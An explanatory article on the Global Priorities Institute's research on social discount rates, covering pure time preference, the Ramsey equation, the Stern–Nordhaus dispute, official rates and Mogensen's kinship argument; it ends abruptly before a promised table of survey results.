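# The Global Priorities Institute on discounting the future: pure time preference and the social discount rate

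## What a social discount rate is and why the institute studied it

To discount is to give a cost or benefit less weight the later it arrives. Governments do this whenever they compare the costs and benefits of a railway, a hospital or a cut in carbon emissions, because the costs come early and much of the benefit comes later. The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. Choosing a rate means taking a view on how much people now should give up for people in the future. Climate change has made this question more pressing, because those who would pay for lower emissions mostly live now, in affluent countries, while those who would benefit most live in poorer countries or do not yet exist.

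A discount rate of a few percent a year has little effect over five years but a large one over centuries. At 3%, a benefit a century from now gets about a twentieth of the weight of the same benefit today, and one two centuries from now gets about one four-hundredth.

### The institute and Greaves's survey

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford, founded in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. By its own account, its philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, with "good" understood impartially. Discounting fits that mission closely because anyone with that aim has to decide whether a benefit in a hundred years counts for as much as the same benefit today. GPI's publications include Andreas Mogensen's paper on whether partiality can justify a discount, Harry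 Lloyd's defence of the view that nearness in time strengthens some duties, and work on social discounting by the economists Maya Eden and Antony Millner.

The survey that best lays out the field, *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017), predates the institute. Hilary Greaves wrote it as a philosopher at Somerville College, Oxford, and then became GPI's founding director (Eva Vivalt, *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*). The survey covers mostly economists' work, but Greaves traces the disputes to their roots in ethics and generally reports positions without taking sides. Greaves leaves out the interests of animals, any value nature has apart from people, the rights of future generations, and the question of which countries should bear the cost of cutting emissions.

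### Value functions, discount factors and discount rates

Greaves considers a benevolent planner who wants the best available history. The planner needs a value function, which economists call a social welfare function, to give each possible history a number, with higher numbers for better histories. Since nobody knows exactly what a policy will lead to, the planner ranks policies by expected value, which is the average of the numbers for the histories that might follow, each weighted by its probability.

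Most of the literature uses one value function:

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

Here N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, c(t) is their average consumption, and u converts a person's consumption into wellbeing. Δ(t) is the weight on wellbeing at time t. The planner multiplies total wellbeing at each moment by its weight and adds up the results across all of time. The formula doesn't require the weight to fall over time. A planner who thinks wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs sets Δ(t) at 1 for every t.

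The formula relies on several simplifying assumptions. It treats health, clean air and everything else that makes a life go well as part of a single quantity called consumption. It adds up wellbeing across people, so a gain in wellbeing counts the same whether it goes to someone well off or badly off. Many philosophers reject this. It treats everyone alive at a given moment as equally rich, a simplification that Greaves calls "far from innocuous". It also takes population size as given, so using it to compare futures with different numbers of people also requires taking a position in population ethics.

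On its natural reading, a value function only ranks outcomes as better or worse and does not determine what any particular person must do. Someone can agree that a charity would do more good with their money and still think it permissible to spend it on a present for their own child.

To get from the value function to a discount rate, suppose society can give up some amount of consumption today and in return gain one unit of consumption t years from now. The largest sacrifice worth making is the discount factor for that date, written R(t). If society should pay at most 25 pence today for a pound's worth of consumption in 2126, the discount factor for 2126 is 0.25. The social discount rate, r, is the proportional speed at which the discount factor falls:

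r = −(1/R) · dR/dt

When r is constant, this gives R(t) = e^(−rt). The exponential is why small disagreements about r become enormous ones about the far future.

R(t), the weight on the things people consume, is easy to confuse with Δ(t), the weight on how well their lives go. The Ramsey equation shows how a planner who holds Δ(t) at 1 forever can still discount consumption steeply.

### The Ramsey equation

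The equation takes its name from Frank Ramsey, who published on optimal saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which Δ(t), the weight given to wellbeing at time t, falls because the wellbeing comes later. The growth rate, g, is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The elasticity, η, measures how fast the benefit of an extra unit of consumption shrinks as people grow richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

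The derivation takes only a few steps. Giving up a little consumption now costs some wellbeing: the amount given up, times the good that one more unit does at today's standard of living. The payoff is one unit in year t. Its worth is the good that one more unit does at the standard of living in year t, times the weight Δ(t). (Population drops out. If N people share the unit, each gets an Nth of it, and the N small gains add up to the good done by one unit.) The project breaks even when cost and payoff match, so the largest worthwhile sacrifice is

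R(t) = Δ(t) · u′(c(t)) / u′(c(0))

where u′ is the good done by one more unit. When a quantity is a product, its rate of decline is the sum of the rates of decline of its factors. Δ(t) declines at δ a year. The good done by one more unit declines by η percent for every 1% rise in consumption, and consumption rises by g percent a year, so that factor declines at ηg. Adding the two gives the Ramsey equation.

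A project makes the history better, according to the value function, if its yearly return is above the discount rate r, and worse if its return is below r. This test works only for projects small enough that they barely change the path of growth. Greaves warns that climate policy may not be that small.

If people a century from now will be poorer than people today, the growth rate g is negative, and the ηg term raises the weight on their consumption.

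### Four reasons to give a later benefit less weight

A single discount rate can combine several different reasons for discounting. One is that later people may be richer, which the ηg term captures. This involves no bias against the future, because the same reasoning favours giving a pound to a poor person over a rich person alive at the same time. It also does not apply to every kind of benefit. HM Treasury, in *Discounting* (2026), told British officials to discount effects on health and length of life at 1.5% a year, when the ordinary rate was 3.5%, because an extra year of life does not lose its worth as incomes rise. After thirty years, a health benefit kept 64% of its weight at the lower rate, while an ordinary benefit kept 36%.

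Later people may also never exist. If humanity has some yearly probability of ending, the extinction rate h, then the expected amount of wellbeing at a future date is smaller the further away that date is. The wellbeing is worth just as much if it occurs. But h is easy to confuse with δ, the rate of pure time preference, because a probability of survival multiplies future wellbeing exactly as a moral weight would.

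Another thought is that the money could earn more elsewhere. The UK government set its rate on this basis until 2003, according to HM Treasury, looking to what funds would return if left in the private sector. Bjørn Lomborg used a similar argument against cutting emissions, on the ground that many unfunded projects in poor countries offered higher returns. Greaves's answer is that this argument and the Ramsey equation address different choices. Suppose that r is 2%, that a sea wall would return 3% a year and that an unfunded vaccination programme would return 5%. Over a century a pound put into the wall grows to about £20, well above the £7.40 it needs to beat spending the pound now. The same pound put into vaccination grows to about £148. So the wall is better than consuming the money, and vaccination is better than the wall. The higher return elsewhere is a reason to fund vaccination first.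 It gives no reason to think that the people behind the wall matter less. (Some economists go further and would have market interest rates fix the social discount rate outright, which is part of the dispute over time preference.)

The remaining reason to discount is lateness itself, and only discounting for this reason is pure time preference. Suppose two children each break an arm, one this year and one in 2126. They feel the same pain, live equally comfortable lives and are equally certain to exist, and no investment is at stake. Someone who thinks the later injury matters less, just because it is later, thinks δ is above zero.

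Pure time preference can be a small part of an official discount rate, as it is in Britain's rate of 3.5%. The Treasury built that rate from 2 percentage points for rising consumption, 1 point for catastrophic risk and half a point for pure time preference. Besides extinction, the point for catastrophic risk covered disruption to projects from natural disasters and a small premium because projects tend to pay off best when incomes are high. For projects running beyond fifty years, the Treasury had officials repeat the calculation without the half point to show how much wealth pure time preference alone was moving from the future to the present.

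### Stern and Nordhaus on climate change

The best-known disagreement over discount rates is between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government, called for large and early cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured a slower start. Greaves attributes their differing views on how much action is worth its cost almost entirely to their discount rates, 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus.

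*Discounting for climate change*, an earlier version of Greaves's survey, gives δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3% for Stern, and δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2% for Nordhaus's 2008 book. The table shows what $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth today under each set of numbers, with continuous discounting, and how that value changes if one economist uses one of the other's figures.

| Assumptions | δ | η | g | r | Worth today |
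|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.3% | $100,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $67,000 |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $16,600 |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | $6,700 |

Stern's figures justify paying up to $247,000 now to prevent the damage, while Nordhaus's justify up to about $6,700.

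Growth and elasticity (η) account for 2.7 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates, and pure time preference (δ) accounts for the other 0.9. At Nordhaus's growth rate, people in 2126 would be more than seven times as rich as people today, compared with less than four times at Stern's. Nordhaus's η then gives much less weight to an extra dollar for people that rich. So rejecting pure time preference is not enough to reach Stern's conclusion, because Nordhaus's other figures still give a rate of 4% when δ is zero.

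Stern's 0.1% takes the place of δ in the equation, but as Greaves points out, it stands for the risk that humanity does not survive. In the terms used here, Stern has δ = 0 and h = 0.1%. That risk is not trivial, since a yearly chance of 0.1% adds up to nearly 10% over a century. On the moral question, the two economists are therefore one percentage point apart. If people exist in 2126, Stern gives their wellbeing full weight, whereas a δ of 1% gives it 37%.

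### Official rates at the end of 2026

The UK Treasury cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in the autumn 2026 Budget and agreed to review the figure every five years, the University of York (2026) reported. On 28 October it revised HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, the manual that departments must follow when they appraise public spending. The cut followed Freeman and Groom's (2026) *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which reached 3% by adding one percentage point for the risk of a typical project to a risk-free rate of 2%. The review kept δ at 0.5%, while acknowledging that some accounts of welfare require zero and that good evidence on the public's preferences is scarce. In the United States, federal agencies weighing the costs and benefits of regulations must report results at both 3% and 7%, according to *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, official guidance on a deregulation order. Damage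 of $1 million a century from now is worth about $50,000 today at 3% and about $900 at 7%. Both rates come from a 2003 circular by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB replaced the circular in 2023 with a version whose default rate was 2%, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Biden Administration Updates Guidance for Evaluating Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Safeguards*. It withdrew that version in February 2025, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records the return of the old one. A separate set of rates from OMB (2026) covers decisions such as whether to lease or buy, and does not apply to regulation or public investment.

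## Arguments for and against giving later wellbeing less weight

### Three arguments for a zero rate

The basic case for setting δ at zero is impartiality between times, which, as Greaves reports, many economists treat as an axiom. On this view, a child's broken arm in 2126 matters as much as one this year. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), the economist Kenneth Arrow, who ended up rejecting a zero rate, quotes Ramsey's verdict that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible". The economist Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". None of this derives impartiality from anything more basic. Most people who write on discounting find impartiality appealing, but they disagree about whether something else outweighs it.

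Another argument uses the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, that her life would go slightly better in the next, and that when she lives makes no difference to anyone else. By the Pareto principle, it is better if she lives later. But if δ is 1% and the two lives are a century apart, the value function ranks the earlier life higher unless the later one contains 2.7 times as much wellbeing. A defender of δ must reject the Pareto principle or deny that the function ranks outcomes by how good they are overall. Some do the latter and treat δ as permissible partiality.

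The remaining argument is that discounting has absurd implications about the past. If the same δ applies to every date, a death in 1826 was worse than a death in 2026, and at 1% a year it was more than seven times as bad. No decision now depends on this comparison. One can avoid the problem by discounting only the future and giving the past and present equal weight, but then people will change their minds about how two dates compare merely because time has passed.

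Greaves illustrates this time inconsistency with Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but gives future enjoyment 60% less weight for each day he has to wait. On Monday he must choose between one doughnut on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. He chooses the one on Tuesday because it is worth 0.4 to him, while the two on Wednesday are worth 0.32. By Wednesday he no longer discounts either day and wishes he had chosen two, as he could have predicted on Monday.

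Greaves calls this foreseeable regret and distinguishes it from foreseeable backtracking. Ben would backtrack if he chose the two Wednesday doughnuts on Monday, knowing that on Tuesday he would try to switch to the one in front of him. He would then have a reason to prevent himself from switching. With a constant rate he never backtracks, because his Monday ranking still holds on Tuesday and changes only when it is too late to act. Greaves thinks regret is arguably the lesser fault, so this argument is weaker than the other two.

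### Excessive sacrifice

The most influential objection to a zero rate of pure time preference is that people alive now would have to sacrifice too much. Invested money grows, so if later wellbeing counts in full, there is a strong case for saving a great deal.

Arrow worked out how much in a simple model. Capital earns a constant return, α, and there is no technical progress, so all growth comes from saving. On the best path, the return on capital equals the discount rate in the Ramsey equation, which is ηg when δ is zero. If society saves a share s of its income, capital and consumption both grow at sα a year. So α = ηsα, which gives

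s = 1/η

If δ is zero, the optimal saving rate is 1/η, whatever the return on investment. Arrow cites estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two thirds of income. Ramsey had found the same formula in 1928 and remarked that it called for far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow considered saving this much an unacceptable strain on the present generation, so he concluded that δ must be positive and tentatively suggested 1%.

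Greaves notes that the objection is stronger here than against utilitarianism in general. Utilitarianism requires rich people to give most of their wealth to the very poor, whereas in Arrow's calculation people would have to make sacrifices for descendants who will be richer than they are.

But the δ of 1% that Arrow proposed doesn't solve the problem in his own model. With time preference included, the formula becomes s = (α − δ)/(ηα). If capital returns 5% and η is 1.5, a δ of 1% lowers the saving rate from 67% to 53%. Lowering it to 25% would take a δ of just over 3%.

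Some economists keep δ at zero and choose a more concave utility function (a higher η). The required saving rate falls to a third at an η of 3 and a quarter at an η of 4. But a higher η also raises the social discount rate, to 6% a year if growth is 2% and η is 3. A planner with these values would do little to make rich descendants richer, but would still do a lot to keep descendants from becoming poor. Others point out that technical progress makes later generations richer without sacrifice by earlier ones, which also lowers the best rate of saving.

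The economists Antony Millner and Heal (2021) give a more general version of the objection in *Choosing the Future*, and neither reply answers it. Under a zero rate, a project that gives each later generation a tiny gain in wellbeing is worthwhile if enough generations benefit, even if the present generation loses all of its wellbeing. Changing η makes no difference, because the gains and losses are already measured in wellbeing.

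Philosophers disagree about whether such demands can justify a yearly discount. Christian Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, thinks they can't. Global poverty may also require large sacrifices from rich people, but that is no reason to give strangers less weight for each mile they are from us. Tarsney thinks worries about sacrifice support at most a flat discount on everyone outside the group that bears the cost. A flat discount might give people in 2126 and people in 2526 half weight each, whereas a δ of 1% gives them 37% and 0.7% respectively.

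Kian Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, agrees that distance in space is no reason to discount but thinks the future is different because of its scale. Wealthy people could end extreme poverty at a fairly minor cost if they coordinated, whereas giving equal weight to centuries or millennia of future people would make everyone alive now "slaves to the future".

Mintz-Woo is right that a flat discount may not be enough, since even at half weight a large enough future population outweighs the present one. But a limit on how much any generation must give up would solve that problem without making people in 2526 count for less than people in 2126. Mintz-Woo's own discount rate reflects the chance, which grows over time, that something such as extinction will stop a policy from making any difference. It is therefore closer to h than to δ in the terms used here, because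 it doesn't depend on how late wellbeing occurs in itself.

Arrow's final proposal also gives all later generations equal weight, but each generation gives itself more. Since every generation will favour itself in turn, Arrow expects them to save roughly as they would if they discounted at a constant rate. He takes this as a foundation for a positive δ. The proposal explains why a society might behave as if it discounted the future, but it doesn't show that later wellbeing is worth less.

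### Infinite futures

If the future never ends, adding up wellbeing without a discount may not give a usable answer. The total is infinite whether every generation has one unit of wellbeing or two, although two is plainly better. If generations alternate between plus one and minus one, the sum never settles on a value.

The economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that the difficulty goes beyond addition. As Millner and Heal set out the theorem, no complete ranking of endless histories can meet three conditions:

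- A history is better if at least one generation gains and none loses.
- Swapping the positions of finitely many generations makes no difference.
- The ranking is continuous, so it does not jump when wellbeing changes by a tiny amount.

Discounting violates the second condition. If there is a limit to how well off any generation can be, any positive δ makes the total finite.

One response is to drop continuity, which makes it possible to keep impartiality. Another is that humanity will eventually die out, so the infinite case never arises. Millner and Heal reply that if δ is zero, the ranking of two policies can depend heavily on the assumed final date, which nobody knows.

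Greaves thinks the most powerful response, for practical purposes, may come from the economist Partha Dasgupta. Even if the mathematics requires a positive δ, an arbitrarily small one will do. Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent a year, at which wellbeing a trillion years from now keeps practically all its weight. So infinite futures don't support a δ of 1%, or even 0.1%. However, Millner and Heal point out that an arbitrarily small δ would do nothing about excessive sacrifice.

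### Democracy and market interest rates

Some economists think the government shouldn't choose δ on ethical grounds. People discount their own future wellbeing, and market interest rates show how much they want in return for waiting. On this view, a democratic government should follow its citizens' preferences and discount as they do. Nordhaus made this argument against Stern, citing returns on capital of around 6%, and accused him of imposing his review's ethics on the world. He also argued that Stern's figures didn't fit the evidence. Even if the observed return were only 4%, Stern's values for growth and η would imply a δ of 2.7%.

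One of Greaves's four replies is that people's impatience about their own lives is weak evidence of how to weigh the lives of others. If someone would rather have a holiday this year than next, it doesn't follow that a stranger's holiday in 2126 matters less.

Another reply is that a government need not copy irrational preferences, even when its policies affect only present citizens. Tarsney cites David Hume, who described his own habit of choosing a smaller, nearer good as a "natural infirmity" that he wanted to escape. Hume would resolve a year ahead to choose the greater good, then give in as the time approached. A government that copied this backtracking would keep abandoning its own plans.

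Greaves also questions whether a democratic government serves only its present citizens. The economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that it does, while Arthur Pigou thought the state was also a trustee for unborn generations. The definition of democracy doesn't settle this, and future people can't vote on it.

The last reply to the appeal to democracy is that a document like Stern's review is meant to contribute to public debate, and voters and their representatives remain free to reject it.

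Tarsney also objects that even if legislators must do whatever voters want, voters still have to decide what to want. The arguments about δ then apply to voters instead of their representatives.

Market rates also don't reflect everyone's preferences. Caplin and Leahy (2023), in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, point out that future generations don't trade in today's markets, and including them would tend to lower the average rate. But people who want to borrow and can't are also missing, and including them would tend to raise it.

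### Eden on the young and the old

Setting a social discount rate below market rates affects people alive today, even if there is no moral reason to follow market rates. Maya Eden's *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, it means putting less weight on the consumption of the old than on that of the young.

Eden assumes that generations overlap, that everyone born in the same year consumes the same amount, and that people can save at the market interest rate. The main ethical assumption is that society is not paternalistic. When a policy moves consumption from one part of a person's life to another, society judges the change as that person would.

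Suppose the market rate is 6% and the social discount rate is 1.5%, the figures that Eden takes from Nordhaus and Stern. The argument compares three small gifts:

1. Someone who is 80 today receives $100. At a social rate of 1.5%, this is as good as giving $244 to someone who is 80 in sixty years' time.
2. The person who will be 80 then is 20 now. At 6% interest, $7.40 saved today grows to $244 by then, so a 20-year-old who is free to save regards the two sums as equally good.
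3. A society that respects this preference must therefore regard $7.40 for a 20-year-old today as just as good as $100 for an 80-year-old today.

Eden uses an approximation and gives the figure as $6. If the 20-year-old would like to borrow more than lenders allow, consumption now is worth even more to them and the figure is lower still. In general, if M is the amount for a 20-year-old that does as much good as $1 for an 80-year-old, then on average over the period

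M ≤ ((1 + social rate) / (1 + market rate))⁶⁰

If the social discount rate equals the market rate, society can value an 80-year-old's consumption as much as a 20-year-old's. As the social rate falls below the market rate, the maximum relative weight society can give the 80-year-old's consumption drops quickly.

Eden also calculates the best distribution of consumption in a standard model, first assuming that people discount their own future wellbeing at 4% a year and that η is 1. If the planner discounts later generations at 4% too, 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds consume the same amount. If the planner uses Stern's 0.1%, 80-year-olds consume a tenth as much as 20-year-olds in every period. The gap depends heavily on these assumptions. With no discount on later generations, 80-year-olds consume 79% as much as 20-year-olds if η is 10, and the same amount if people don't discount their own futures.

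Low discounting can still benefit the old in the very long run. In a version of the model that includes climate change, the patient planner's policy makes every age group better off starting about 800 years from now. After 2,000 years, average consumption is 56 times what it would be under the impatient planner.

Eden's result shows that a low social discount rate, equal concern for all ages and respect for people's own saving decisions are incompatible when market rates are high. It is not an argument that later wellbeing matters less. A society could resolve the conflict by giving priority to the young or by discounting later generations. It could also decide that people save too little for their own good, which is one way to understand pension subsidies. This option should appeal to anyone who answers the democracy argument by calling impatience irrational. Finally, Eden suggests letting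 the value function depend on the context instead of using the same one for every decision.

Caplin and Leahy conclude that a government that wants to help later generations can do better by moving money from old to young than by funding projects that return less than the market rate. They assume that the government can make such transfers freely, and they set aside harms that market prices leave out. Climate change is such a harm, so their conclusion applies to it only in part.

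### Combining rival theories

Experts still disagree widely about δ and η. Millner and Heal use a survey of economists who have published on discounting to show how much this matters. With growth of 2% a year, a benefit of $1 million in a century is worth $1 million today on one respondent's values and $2 on another's. Millner and Heal doubt that either side is making a simple mistake. They ask how a society could fairly combine several value functions instead of trying to find the one correct one.

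The simplest way to combine theories that disagree about δ, the rate of pure time preference, is to give each theory a weight and add up their weighted value functions. Suppose a theory with a δ of zero and a theory with a δ of 3% get equal weight. The combined δ is about 1.5% over one year but averages only 0.64% a year over a century, because the second theory discounts wellbeing that far away so heavily that most of its combined value comes from the first. As the horizon gets longer, the combined rate gets closer to the lowest rate in the group.

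This brings back the more serious kind of time inconsistency. If each generation applies the same weights afresh, it will discount the next few years more steeply than its predecessors planned and want to change their plans. Millner and Heal think this does little harm when the government judges small projects. For larger decisions, they consider having each generation vote only on its own consumption. In their model, the outcome follows the median voter's δ, and a majority always prefers that outcome to the one produced by adding up the theories. Another solution is to remove the inconsistency by shifting weight towards the more patient theories as time passes.

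The Global Priorities Institute also discusses a rule from the economists Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke, under which a planner must respect any preference that all present and future people share. If the planner must also be time-consistent, and people differ enough in how they value consumption, the planner's rate of pure time preference (δ) must be lower than the rate any individual favours.

A third approach, from Millner's own work, has no central planner. Each person keeps their preferred theory but accepts that they might change their mind, and so gives some weight to what their future self would value. People who do this come to agree about the discount rate for the very distant future, however much they disagree about the near future. In Millner's calculations, even one change of mind every forty years or so greatly reduces the disagreement over long horizons.

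Millner and Heal conclude that the rate for safe benefits in the distant future should be very low. Three different methods support this conclusion, which is some evidence for it, but each depends on its own ethical choices. Someone has to choose the weights and put the theories on a common scale before adding them up. People who favour a δ of 3% could reasonably complain that their view has almost no influence over the distant future. Millner's approach avoids a central planner, but a person who is certain of their own theory has no reason to give weight to views they never expect to hold.

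## Whether closeness to the next generation justifies a discount

Parents may care more about their own children without thinking that other people's children matter less. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen asks whether people alive now may favour the next generation over later ones in the same way. The title of Mogensen's 2019 working paper, *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, comes from Stern, who rejected pure time preference in his review but later wrote that this argument for it had some traction.

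### Discounting for kinship

Mogensen starts from a common argument for a zero rate, which the philosopher Simon Caney also makes. Being born later doesn't make anyone less deserving or less needy, so it can't lower their moral status. Mogensen agrees about status but doesn't think a zero rate follows. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, yet he doesn't think she has a higher moral status or that strangers should care about her as he does. His reason for caring more about her is agent-relative, meaning it depends on who is acting.

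The view that he calls discounting for kinship applies this to generations:

1. People may, and perhaps must, give extra weight to the wellbeing of their own children. The next generation consists of our children, or of our nephews and nieces if we have none.
2. The extra weight shrinks with each further generation, because grandchildren are more distant relatives than children, and great-grandchildren are more distant still.
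3. So people alive now may give each later generation less weight than the one before it.

Kinship here means whatever family ties justify partiality, biological or not. On this view, later descendants get less weight because they are nearly always more distant relatives, not because they live later, so strictly speaking the discount isn't pure time preference. But it enters the Ramsey equation in the same place, as a weight on wellbeing that falls over time.

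A value function that ranks histories impartially cannot include such a weight. Mogensen responds by citing the philosopher J. Paul Kelleher, who points out that economists could keep Ramsey's mathematics without his utilitarianism. Δ(t) can then express how much the present generation is permitted to care about each later one. But this changes what the discount rate means. If δ comes from kinship, a project that returns less than r might still make history better, even though the present generation may be entitled to turn it down.

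### Parfit's objections

Derek Parfit discussed the idea in less than a page of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that people may favour closer relatives but denied that this could justify the discount rate economists normally use.

One of Parfit's objections is that special relationships make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harms. If he is right, kinship might excuse doing less to benefit people in 2326, but not a policy that kills them.

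Mogensen replies first that large policies affect who has children with whom, and when. After a few centuries, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and on some accounts a policy can't harm people who would never have existed without it. In his stronger reply, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Diverting it may be permissible, but the reasons against doing so seem much stronger if the one person is your own child, so relationships do seem to affect the morality of killing.

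The trolley case counts against Parfit's claim as he stated it, but not against a narrower version. Most people think a parent may buy a child a bicycle instead of giving the money to save a stranger's life, but hardly anyone thinks the parent may kill a stranger to get the bicycle. Partiality gives extra protection to those close to us, but it does much less to weaken the ban on harming others. Emitting greenhouse gases looks more like harming people than failing to help them, so kinship may justify a steeper discount on benefits to distant descendants than on damage done to them.

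Parfit also objected that a discount based on kinship can't continue at a constant rate. Concern for relatives comes on top of the concern we owe to everyone. Once the extra has faded away, the general concern remains, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. In symbols, let a stranger's wellbeing have a weight of 1, let b(t) be the extra weight for a descendant born t years after our children, and measure everything relative to our children:

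Δ(t) = (1 + b(t)) / (1 + b(0))

As b(t) approaches zero, Δ(t) levels off at 1/(1 + b(0)) and δ falls to zero. Suppose that our children count for 100 times as much as strangers, the extra weight halves with each generation, and generations are 30 years apart. Then δ averages 2.3% a year between our children and our grandchildren, but 0.3% a year between the tenth generation and the eleventh, when a descendant counts for little more than a stranger.

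Mogensen accepts that the discount rate must fall. This makes the planner time-inconsistent, but he denies that a society has to be consistent in the way a person does. People in 2126 will have different children to favour, and people with different loyalties can choose differently without being inconsistent.

### Living strangers and unrelated descendants

Comparing descendants with living strangers also limits how far the descendants' weight can fall. A δ of 1.5% a year would give people 500 years from now a weight of 1/1.015⁵⁰⁰, or 1 in 1,710. If a descendant can't count for less than a living stranger, anyone who accepts that weight must also put a gain for one of their own people ahead of equal gains for 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". A rate that varies over time requires the same loyalty if it brings the weight down to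 1 in 1,710 by that date.

Kinship also gives people no reason to discount those they aren't related to. Lomborg calculated that what rich countries would spend to meet the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on emissions, would pay for extending basic health care, education, water and sanitation to everyone in the developing world. For many citizens of rich countries, the people who would gain from either choice are strangers, whether they live now or in 2126. On kinship grounds, such citizens should set δ at zero when they compare the two options.

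If closeness justifies a discount, there is no single rate for everyone, because one person's descendants are strangers to another. Mogensen therefore can't ask how much "we" may discount future people without saying who is discounting whom. By contrast, economists who study climate policy normally assume one rate for whole generations.

### Global collectivism

Mogensen tries to remove these limits by changing who makes the decision. Stern wrote about what the world community should do, and Nordhaus's model recommends a carbon price for the whole world. All the people now alive may together have reasons to favour the next generation, even if no individual does. Mogensen calls this idea global collectivism.

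He illustrates it with two parents. Hiroko's son Kasei and Nadezhda's daughter Nikki are drowning, and so is Zoya, a stranger to all of them. Neither parent can save anyone alone, but together they can save exactly two people. Nadezhda has no reason of her own to prefer saving Nikki and Kasei to saving Nikki and Zoya, because Kasei and Zoya are both strangers to her. Likewise, Hiroko has no reason of her own to prefer saving Kasei and Nikki to saving Kasei and Zoya. Yet together they seem to have most reason to save their two children.

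If humanity is like the two parents, everyone born later is a descendant of the group, so the group has no unrelated future people to consider and can apply one discount factor to each later generation as a whole. There also seem to be no living strangers to compare descendants with, so a discount of any size would be allowed.

That last step fails, as the philosopher Alex Dietz pointed out to Mogensen. We might have discovered human beings living on other planets, who would be strangers to the whole world community. That there are none is only chance, and it shouldn't affect how steeply we may discount our descendants. So we can still ask how many such strangers' lives we would trade for one of ours. If 1,710 is too many, then a weight of 1 in 1,710 is too low for people 500 years from now, as before.

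In the drowning case, each parent gets what they most want, so an ordinary bargain between them would lead to the same choice. But in climate policy, a Norwegian who pays to protect children in Bangladesh instead of Bangladeshis born a century later gets nothing comparable for their own family. Global collectivism can justify that choice only if the group's reasons apply to members whose own children aren't at stake.

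Mogensen leaves open whether they do. He also doesn't settle whether the members of the world community are individual people, states or the signatories of the United Nations climate convention. Humanity as a whole has no procedure for making decisions, so it may not be an agent that can have reasons. But perhaps people can have reasons together without forming an agent, just as the students in a class can be twelve in number although no single student is.

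He also doesn't explain how the group's reasons arise from those of its members. A parent's reasons can't simply pass to the group, because the world community isn't anyone's parent. Adding up individual partiality wouldn't obviously justify a discount either. A person has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents. If each ancestor's partiality halves with every generation while the number of ancestors doubles, the total stays the same, and the group has no reason to discount. Global collectivism therefore needs another way to combine people's reasons, or individual partiality that falls by more than half with each generation.

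### What is permitted and what is required

Mogensen argues that people may put themselves before their descendants but don't have to, since nobody thinks it wrong for a parent to care more about a child than about themselves. But ordinary morality seems to require some partiality towards nearer descendants over more distant ones, and to permit much more. A parent may buy their child an expensive present instead of helping children in extreme poverty, but doesn't have to. A parent who gave their own child no extra weight, however, would be open to criticism. Most of any discount for kinship is therefore optional, and a government that uses a high δ on these grounds is permitted but not required to do so.

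Mogensen suggests that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, the weight on future wellbeing should never drop below 1/500. He doesn't derive this number, which rests on a judgement about how much partiality towards one's own people is reasonable. In his example of the present, he says common sense lets the parent weight their own child's welfare at hundreds or thousands of times that of a poor stranger. At a thousand times, the floor would be lower, at 1/1,000. People who distrust ordinary attitudes to poverty will want it much higher than 1/500. Mogensen accepts that a discount with a floor doesn't remove the worry about excessive sacrifice, and he refers to the philosopher Matthew Rendall for a similar point.

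Mogensen has presented the argument with varying confidence. In a June 2019 talk, *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, he aimed neither to defend nor to reject this kind of discounting. In the working paper that October, which contains the figures of 1,710 and 1/500, he argued that it is justifiable and called combining it with global collectivism morally acceptable. In the abstract of the version published in *Philosophical Studies* (Mogensen 2022, *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*), he considers its "plausibility" and adds climate change as an example of a decision for the whole world. He still holds that the limits largely disappear for such decisions.

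### Lloyd's Robust Temporalism

Mogensen treats nearness in time as a proxy for kinship. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) defends Robust Temporalism, the view that nearness in time itself always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. On this view, we must sometimes save a smaller group of people instead of a larger one because the smaller group is nearer in time.

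Lloyd's main example is a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The other will destroy a different town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. She can deactivate only one. Many people Lloyd has discussed the case with think she should save the 5,000. A constant discount of about 0.26% a year would be enough to support that choice.

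This evidence is informal, and people may be responding to something besides time. Seventy years is a long time, in which the launcher could fail or the second town could get a warning. The example rules out both possibilities, but they may still influence people's judgments.

Caney had cited a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick as evidence that the public doesn't discount later lives. Lloyd thinks that, on balance, it points the other way. These are the results they discuss:

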